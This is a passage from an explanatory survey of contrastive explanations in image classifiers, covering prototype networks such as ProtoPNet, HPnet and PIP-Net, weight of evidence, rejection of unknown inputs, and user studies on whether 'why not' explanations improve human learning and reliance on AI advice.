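In the first stage of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A patch that resembles the head of a Brewer's sparrow therefore counts against "clay-colored sparrow". In the last stage, Chen and colleagues penalize the absolute size of the weights that link prototypes to other classes, which pushes these weights towards zero. They wanted the network to rely less on elimination, which means assigning a bird to one species because it doesn't belong to another. Elimination is weak when the list of classes is incomplete, because a bird that isn't a Brewer's sparrow could belong to a species that isn't on the list.

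Singh and Yow made the opposite choice in *These do not look like those* (2021). According to *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022), their network, NP-ProtoPNet, fixes the last layer and uses negative reasoning to improve classification. There is a reasonable case for using negative reasoning, since people rule out a species because they see a feature of another one, and an explanation that lists only supporting evidence can't show what counted against a class.

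However, the disagreement is partly about presentation. In a photo of a clay-colored sparrow, Chen and colleagues' network gave the prototype of that species' head a score of 3.954 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head 1.447. If we use only these two prototypes, and include a third species with no prototype that matches the photo, two different sets of weights give these logits:

| Weight for own class / other classes | Clay-colored sparrow | Brewer's sparrow | Third species |
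|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −0.5 | 3.23 | −0.53 | −2.70 |
| 1.5 / 0 | 5.93 | 2.17 | 0 |

The second set of weights is the first with 0.5 added to each weight. Like the earlier shift in the fur weights, this leaves the probabilities unchanged for every photo. The penalty in the last stage could therefore remove all the original negative weights without changing any probabilities. A larger positive weight for one class would rank the classes the same way as equal negative weights for all the others. So if a network becomes more accurate by using those negative weights, the improvement must come from their effect on training.

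Negative weights matter when they differ between classes. A long snout might count strongly against "cat" but not against "wolf". Shifting both weights by the same amount preserves that difference, so it can't make both zero, but it can make both positive or zero. A rule against negative weights therefore doesn't by itself restrict which class wins, whereas requiring most weights to be zero does.

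The choice of weights also affects how many prototypes it takes to explain a single logit. With weights of 1 and −0.5, all 2,000 prototypes contribute to the logit for "clay-colored sparrow". With weights of 1.5 and 0, only that species' ten prototypes do. Explaining why clay-colored sparrow scored higher than Brewer's sparrow takes twenty prototypes in both cases, because the others contribute equally to both logits.

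### Placing a new class under a known parent

A contrast between two similar classes leaves out the evidence they share, such as the wheels of an ambulance and a pickup truck. HPnet, the network in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019), keeps that evidence by first choosing between broad classes, such as animals, vehicles and weapons, and then between the classes within the chosen one. Each choice has its own prototypes and its own softmax. Wheels can explain why HPnet classifies a photo as a vehicle rather than an animal, and a siren can explain why it then chooses ambulance rather than pickup truck.

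The probability of a specific class is the product of the probabilities along its path. For example, if "vehicle" has a probability of 0.9 and "ambulance" has 0.8 among vehicles, the probability of "ambulance" is 0.72.

This structure also allows the answer "a vehicle, but not one of the known kinds". For each parent class, Hase and colleagues trained a detector to separate known from new members. The known vehicles were ambulances, pickups and sports cars, and the new ones were taxis, forklifts, tractors and mountain bikes. To test the detector on one new class, they trained it with the other three. In one example, the network gave a forklift a probability of 0.999 for "vehicle", mainly because of a wheel, and the detector classified it as a new kind of vehicle.

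On average, though, HPnet put photos from new classes under the correct parent only 62.2% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing and 93.6% for photos from known classes. An ordinary VGG-16 network did equally well on the new classes (62.3%) when the researchers added up its probabilities within each broad class. The hierarchy therefore provided explanations at each level but didn't make the network better at placing new objects. HPnet also gave some wrong classes very high probabilities, such as 0.992 for "everyday object" on a photo of a revolver. It classified only 53% of revolvers as weapons.

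The detectors were correct about 74% of the time on an even mix of known and new classes, where guessing gives 50%. This figure comes from logistic regression on the network's logits, so the prototypes explain why the forklift is classified as a vehicle but not why it is flagged as new. Every new class in the test also belonged under one of the known parents. For an input that doesn't, such as a brick wall, the first softmax would still divide all the probability among the broad classes unless a detector at that level rejected it.

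Separating the levels can also hide what a prototype responds to. One of HPnet's ambulance prototypes responded to writing, and a wine bottle activated it strongly. This does no harm if the network has already classified the bottle as a non-vehicle. But a new kind of vehicle with writing on its side, such as a delivery van, would reach the stage where writing counts as evidence for "ambulance".

### Scores that can stay near zero

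Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, allow only positive evidence and remove the final softmax once training is over. For each cell of the grid, their network divides a total of one among all its prototypes. A prototype's presence score p_d is its largest share in any cell, so it lies between 0 and 1. The score for class k is

$$o_k=\sum_d w_{dk}\,p_d,\qquad w_{dk}\ge 0$$

These scores don't have to add up to one. If a photo contains no relevant prototype, every class scores close to zero, and the program can report that the input is unrecognised. A photo with both a cat and a dog can get high scores for both classes.

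We can make a similar version of the four-feature classifier by replacing its negative weights with zero and limiting each feature to a maximum of 1:

| Input | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Broom | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rabbit | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Brick wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broom can't score more than 2 for "cat", however prominent its bristles are, so a threshold of 4 rejects it. In the original classifier, more bristles raised the cat logit without limit. The rabbit still matches the cat because no prototype represents long ears.

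During training, the network does need probabilities. Nauta and colleagues apply a softmax to ln(o_k² + 1) instead of to the scores themselves, and because the exponential cancels the logarithm, this simplifies to

$$p_k=\frac{o_k^2+1}{\sum_j (o_j^2+1)}$$

With an ordinary softmax, scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1 give the second class a probability of 0.983, which leaves little reason to reduce the other scores. The new formula gives that class about 0.85, so training continues to remove unnecessary weights. More than 99% of the weights ended up at zero.

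The formula's probabilities also depend on the overall level of the scores. Adding 2 to each of the cat photo's scores would lower the probability of "cat" from 0.62 to 0.55, whereas an ordinary softmax's probabilities would stay the same. Training therefore discourages evidence that every class shares, such as the eyes. This makes a score near zero more meaningful, but the network may lose features that show only that a photo contains an animal.

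PIP-Net still uses a softmax to divide a total of one among the prototypes for each patch. A patch of broom must therefore either match some prototype or have small shares spread over many. One version of PIP-Net, trained on 37 cat and dog breeds, had 768 prototypes, of which about 172 had a non-zero weight for any class. An unfamiliar patch contributes nothing if it mainly matches one of the other 596 or so, or if its share for every prototype is below 0.1, because the program ignores scores that low. But training on cats and dogs can't guarantee that the broom's bristles won't match the whisker prototype.

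### How well PIP-Net rejects unknown pictures

Nauta and colleagues tested PIP-Net on photos of pets, birds (CUB) and cars, with a separate threshold for each class. The FPR@95 was:

| Known pictures | Unknown pets | Unknown birds | Unknown cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | |

These error rates are low, but telling pets from cars is easy compared with recognising that a dog's breed isn't on the list. The table also has no results for other detectors on the same pictures, so it doesn't show how much the design helped. Nauta and colleagues' *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (2023) includes a few harder examples. Pictures without animals scored zero for every breed, while a water buffalo got low scores because it slightly resembled a black dog. A new breed of dog would presumably score much higher.

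PIP-Net was also fairly accurate. The version built on ResNet-50 correctly labelled 82.0% of the bird photos, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. A version built on ConvNeXt, a newer network, reached 84.3% and used about ten prototypes to explain a bird photo, four of them for the predicted class. On a collection whose 158 classes were more varied, however, this version reached 85%, while an ordinary ConvNeXt network reached 91%.

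Positive evidence isn't enough to identify a class defined by the absence of something. Nauta and colleagues give a toy example with two classes: pictures that contain a sun or a dog, and pictures that contain neither. They argue that an easily understood model would learn one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. With only those two prototypes and no negative weights, a picture with neither would score zero for both classes, just as an unknown picture would.

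Medical images raise the same problem. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on classifying chest X-rays, describes a PIP-Net with 768 prototypes that can add evidence for a class but never subtract it. If all the classes are diseases, a healthy chest and a photo of a cat should both score zero. The network would need a class for healthy chests, with its own prototypes, to tell them apart. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, found that PIP-Net's decisions agreed with medical classification standards, which is encouraging for images that belong to the known classes.

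### Do the matching patches look alike to people?

A prototype explanation is useful only if people can see what the matching patches have in common. The network compares patches as lists of numbers, and two patches with similar numbers can look quite different. Nauta and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" and cite work by Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) and Kim and colleagues (2022) that also found it.

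The gap can arise because ProtoPNet's training rewards it for giving photos of the same class the same prototypes, so it could learn a single prototype that responds to both the sun and the dog. The model would classify the pictures correctly, but a user who saw a sun as the prototype's illustration would not know why it matched a dog.

PIP-Net has an extra stage of training, before it learns the classes, that is meant to prevent this. The program makes two altered versions of each photo, for example with different colours or brightness, and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. The loss for a pair of patches is −ln(z′ · z″), where z′ and z″ list each patch's share for every prototype. The loss is zero only if both patches belong entirely to the same prototype. A second term penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of photos, since the network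 could otherwise assign every patch to a single prototype.

Nauta and colleagues checked the result with bird photos in which people had marked the body parts. For each prototype, they took the ten patches that matched it best and measured how often these showed the same part. The average "purity" on test photos was:

| Network | Purity |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet | 0.46 |
| ProtoPool, ResNet | 0.36 |
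| ProtoTree, ResNet | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

PIP-Net did better than the others with the same kind of base network, but changing the base network from ResNet to ConvNeXt made a larger difference. Purity is also an imperfect measure of whether people understand a prototype. Ten patches that all show heads count as pure even if the network is responding to something in them that people can't see. A prototype for "anything bright blue" scores badly, although its meaning is obvious.

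Later papers suggest that the problem remains. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning, and proposes adjusting the prototypes interactively for each user. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) criticises prototype networks more generally for learning repetitive and redundant concepts, so ten prototypes that all show a bird's head may amount to only one reason.

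Some users may also lack the knowledge to interpret a clear prototype. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that a prototype often made sense next to the matching part of the test photo but was hard to identify alone, especially for bird species that only experts can tell apart. One response is to add another explanation of each ProtoPNet prototype, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does. This may help users, but it brings back the kind of separate calculation that the design was meant to avoid.

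Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that existing prototype networks respond to the entire image, contrary to what their heatmaps show. ProtoPNet's software enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the photo and marks the best-matching area, as though the cell depended only on the pixels beneath it, but in a deep network each cell can draw on a much larger area. They propose restrictions on the network's design to fix this. If a "head" prototype also depends on the background, its contribution to the logit is still exact, but the picture of the head is the wrong explanation for it.

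### Weight of evidence

Prototype networks give reasons as points in a score, and the sign of those points can depend on an arbitrary shift in the weights. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use a quantity with a fixed zero. The weight of evidence for hypothesis h over hypothesis h′ is

$$\text{woe}(h/h':e)=\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

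The weight of evidence is positive if the evidence e is more probable under h, negative if e is more probable under h′, and zero if e is equally probable under both. For example, if a fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in those without it, the fever's weight of evidence for flu is ln 2, or about 0.69.

By Bayes' rule, the weight of evidence is the amount by which an observation changes the log odds:

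$$\ln\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=\ln\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\text{woe}(h/h':e)$$

Suppose a symptom has a probability of 0.8 under flu and 0.1 under a cold. The ratio is 8, and the weight of evidence is about 2.08. If colds are four times as common as flu, a patient with the symptom is twice as likely to have flu as a cold. Showing the two terms separately lets a user see whether a diagnosis depends on the symptom or on how common the disease is.

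The weights for several features can be added together, as long as each feature's probability takes the earlier features into account. The order can affect how much weight each feature gets. For example, if two symptoms always occur together, the one considered first gets all the weight.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want explanations to cover every rejected class, but comparing one disease with a hundred thousand others at once would help little. Their program therefore rules out one group of classes at a time. It might first explain why an illness is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is flu rather than another viral disease. If it removes half of the remaining classes each time, it needs about ten steps for 1,000 classes.

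Weight of evidence also gives credit to absences, which attributions measured from zero ignore. Suppose that each feature in the cat and dog photos varies independently around its class average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weights of evidence for "cat" over "dog" are then:

| Input | Fur | Whiskers | Long snout | Eyes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
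| Broom, whisker value 3 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The missing snout supports "cat" as much as the whiskers do in the real cat photo. The broom has three times as much evidence for "cat" over "dog" as the cat does. Its feature values are about 160,000 times less probable for a cat than the average cat's are, but they are even less probable for a dog, so the ratio favours "cat".

The symptom example has the same limitation. Probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0001 also give a ratio of 8, but the symptom is then very rare in both diseases, and the patient may have neither. Unlike a standard softmax classifier, a program that calculates weight of evidence has to estimate these probabilities, so it could show them next to the ratio. Low probabilities would be a useful warning that neither hypothesis fits, but not proof, because a detailed observation can be improbable even under the correct hypothesis.

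Weight of evidence is part of the classifier only when the classifier models the probability of the input for each class. For other classifiers, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model to the classifier's predictions, and errors in that model can make the explanation wrong. They tested the method with a classifier and a second model that both assumed features were independent within each class, and their estimates became more accurate with more data. The test doesn't show how well the method works when that assumption is false, as it is for neighbouring pixels in a photo.

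They also asked ten machine-learning practitioners to use the method to answer questions about a program that sorted news articles into six categories. Most could use the explanations, but seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial. Some confused negative weights of evidence with negative feature values, and two of them gave wrong answers as a result.

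## Do people judge or decide better when told why not?

A correct explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Tim Miller's 2019 review gave reasons to expect that contrastive explanations would help people, and researchers have since tested AI-generated contrasts as both teaching material and advice.

### Learning to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues used their region-swapping program to teach people bird species. Participants saw a photo and chose between two species, with an example photo of each for comparison. In one version of the lesson, participants who answered wrong saw highlights on the two regions the program would swap, one in the photo and one in an image of the other species. In a second version they saw a Grad-CAM heatmap instead, and in a third they learned only that the answer was wrong. Participants then classified new photos without examples or feedback.

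The 26 participants were graduate students in machine learning, and each completed about six sessions. Their average test accuracy was 78.8% with the swapped regions, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with no explanation. Each session had only five test photos, so the lead over Grad-CAM amounts to one extra correct answer every four or five sessions. The lead over Grad-CAM was significant only at the 51% confidence level, and the lead over no explanation only at 87%. Researchers usually require 95%. In a follow-up that didn't include Grad-CAM, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 72.4% with the swapped regions and 61.7% with no explanation.

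*SCOUT* changed the lesson by darkening everything outside the highlighted regions, so that learners couldn't rely on other parts of the photo. It used two warblers that can't be told apart by colour alone. Before the lesson, every learner answered "Don't know" for every photo. After studying ten pairs of photos, learners who saw the highlighted regions classified 20 more with an average accuracy of 95%, compared with 60% for those who saw randomly chosen regions and 77% for those who saw whole photos.

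The whole photos contained everything in the highlighted regions, so highlighting must have helped by directing attention to the right places, not by adding information. An ordinary heatmap might have done this too, but the experiment didn't include one. It also covered only one pair of species, and the result has no significance test.

A larger study suggests that 95% was unusually high. Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 online workers and tested 155 pairs of species. They hid the species names because a name like "Red Headed Woodpecker" reveals the answer. Average accuracy was 77.4% with *SCOUT*'s regions, 76.7% with those from Goyal's program and 80.5% with Vandenhende's own method, which tries to match the same body part in both birds.

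They then repeated the test with photos for which their method matched body parts much better than the other two. Accuracy was 82.1% with their method but fell to 62.8% and 64.3% with the others. They chose these photos to exaggerate the difference, but the result suggests that people learn little from a contrast between one bird's head and another bird's legs. All three methods were contrastive, so the study can't show whether people would have learned as much from an ordinary heatmap.

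### An explanation aimed at the user's likely mistake

The bird lessons taught people to work without the AI. In most workplaces people would keep using it, and they may learn nothing if they just accept its answers. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether contrasting the AI's answer with the user's own likely answer would help people learn.

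Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, 62, who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and that people often do it indoors and in groups, as Natalie preferred. The contrastive explanation said that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates was better for flexibility.

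To produce the contrast, the researchers fitted one linear model to an expert's choices and another to ordinary people's choices. The first model supplied the correct exercise and the second the foil. The program then used the expert model's weights to calculate a contrastive attribution for the two exercises, and GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences.

The researchers analysed 628 people recruited online. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 with one type of help, then five more alone. The accuracy figures below are for the last five questions, adjusted for performance on the first five:

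| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted answer than from the ordinary explanation. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), which is less than half a question out of five. The study measured learning only within a single session, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

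While people had the AI's help, the type of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy, which was 58% with the ordinary explanation and 56% with the predicted contrast. Without help, their accuracy was 31%. But the researchers had set the AI to be right on 10 of the 14 questions (71%), so participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

### The contrast or the extra information?

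The contrastive explanation left out the factors on which the two exercises were equal, so it usually contained fewer reasons than the ordinary one. But it also included which exercise other people would choose and why that choice was worse. Participants may have learned more because of this extra information about a common mistake.

The explanations with random foils help separate these possibilities, because they had the same format and also presented the foil as many people's choice. Participants who saw them scored only two points higher afterwards than those who saw ordinary explanations. This suggests the choice of foil matters more than the contrastive format. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's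 needs, so it was often a reasonable foil.

By Miller's account, the participant's own answer should be the best foil, but it did no better than the predicted foil. This may be partly because participants whose answer matched the AI's got an ordinary explanation, so they saw fewer contrasts. Participants also had to answer before they received any help.

### Persuading people to accept a wrong answer

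All these contrasts supported the AI's recommendation, even when it was wrong. In those cases, the researchers made the AI recommend the most likely human mistake and used the second most likely one as the foil. Participants accepted these wrong recommendations about as often with the predicted contrast as with the ordinary explanation. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.27, which rules out a large effect in either direction but not a small one.

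Participants could partly tell good advice from bad. Across all the groups with AI help, the overall accuracy implies that they accepted roughly 73% of the correct recommendations and between 54% and 59% of the wrong ones. But on the questions that the AI got wrong, they answered only 14% correctly, while people without help answered 29% correctly.

Earlier studies found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. Buçinca and colleagues didn't find this when participants gave their own answer first and then saw an explanation that contrasted the advice with it. They suggest that explaining why the participant's choice was worse may have been especially persuasive. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't compare such explanations with ordinary ones shown at the same point.

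Contrastive explanations that present both sides can also help people avoid wrong answers. In a fact-checking study cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when it gave evidence both for and against a claim. In the exercise study, however, the foil was always a worse choice than the recommendation, so a fair account of both would still have favoured the AI's recommendation.

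### Evidence for and against every option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, criticised contrastive explanations in general as persuasive, because they give only evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives. A user who prefers another option can learn why the machine rejected it, but not what evidence supports it.

His alternative, "evaluative AI", doesn't necessarily recommend anything. The user proposes an option, and the program gives the evidence for and against it. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who considers basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two conditions.

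Miller argues that this fits how experts work. He cites a study in which trainee anaesthetists who formed an early diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it did better than those who kept an open mind about every possibility. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach will probably take more mental effort. He recommends it for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to compare options for.

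In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal in two experiments. They believe these were the first controlled comparison of it with common alternatives. Participants saw six facts about a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw that evidence but not the prediction. A third saw the weight of evidence for all three prices but no prediction.

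Participants divided 100 points among the prices according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers scored these judgments with a measure that penalises confident mistakes. A price given 70 points incurs a penalty of 0.09 if it is correct and 0.49 if it is wrong.

People who saw evidence for every price made better decisions than the other two groups. They followed wrong predictions less often than the group that saw the AI's recommendation, but they were slightly more likely to go against correct ones. They also relied more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge.

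The experiments support Miller's proposal, but they don't isolate the effect of contrast. Weight of evidence compares one option with all the others combined, so every group saw a kind of contrast. The third group saw evidence about two more prices than the first group and got no recommendation, and either difference could have helped. The second group also got no recommendation, but it is a weak comparison because evidence is hard to use without knowing which price it supports.

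The third group could also have worked out the AI's prediction by adding up the weights of evidence for each price and choosing the price with the highest total. Le and colleagues explain that a program can choose this way when the options are equally common in the data, as the three prices were.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to images. Its tool shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, based on visual concepts instead of facts in a table. The results of Le and colleagues are about house prices, which are familiar to most people, so they may not carry over to doctors who use such a tool.

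### Unfamiliar cases and interactive explanations

An AI's advice is less reliable on inputs unlike its training data, so people might be able to contribute more there. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. The tasks were predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identifying a person's profession from a short biography, choosing among five options.

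They trained the AI on older defendants and longer biographies, then tested it on similar cases and on out-of-distribution ones, which were defendants under about 25 and shorter biographies. Before the two worked together, their accuracies were:

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, OOD cases | AI, OOD cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
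| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on out-of-distribution cases, partly because the AI got worse, but people never did significantly better than the AI. In the pretrial task, people were less likely to agree with the AI's wrong predictions about younger defendants than about older ones. This was true of some groups in the reoffending task, but not in the profession task.

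Some participants saw a static explanation, which coloured the important features or words. Others could also look for their own counterfactual explanations by changing a defendant's details or deleting words from a biography and seeing how the prediction changed.

Interactive explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions. They may have reinforced some people's biases. In the reoffending task, participants who used them were more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced their decisions. In the pretrial task, they named age more often and prior convictions less often, although prior convictions were among the best predictors.

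One problem may be that people didn't know which changes to try. In a pilot study with 15 people, some hardly used the controls, and one said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." A program that searches for the smallest change would avoid this problem, but the study didn't test one.

### Does liking an explanation mean that it helped?

Participants in the pretrial and reoffending tasks found the AI's help more useful when it was interactive, but the interactivity didn't improve their decisions. Surveying them only on whether they liked the explanations would have wrongly suggested that it did.

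In the exercise study, how much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less (a correlation of −0.09). People who felt more connected to the AI, which included trusting it, were more accurate overall (0.26) but also followed more of its wrong recommendations (0.22). People who accept more advice, right or wrong, would be expected to show both patterns. Participants who saw a contrast with their own answer felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the predicted contrast, but didn't learn significantly less.

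Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred an adviser who gives an answer and defends it to one who comments on the person's own ideas. This shows that his proposal appeals to people, but it is not evidence that the second adviser leads to better decisions. He also notes that, in earlier experiments, people least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

### Inputs that belong to no class

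None of these experiments tested contrastive explanations on inputs outside all the known classes. Every bird belonged to one of the two species people could choose from, and every house had a low, medium or high price. The out-of-distribution cases that Liu and colleagues used also had a correct answer among the options, since a young defendant either reoffends or doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues showed people dogs of unknown breeds, but with ordinary heatmaps rather than contrastive explanations.

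The closest evidence comes from the exercise questions the AI got wrong. When participants saw a predicted or random contrast on these questions, both exercises in the contrast were wrong, just as "cat" and "dog" are both wrong for a broom. Most participants still chose the one the AI recommended. However, they could have picked the right exercise from the other five, whereas the broom has no right label.
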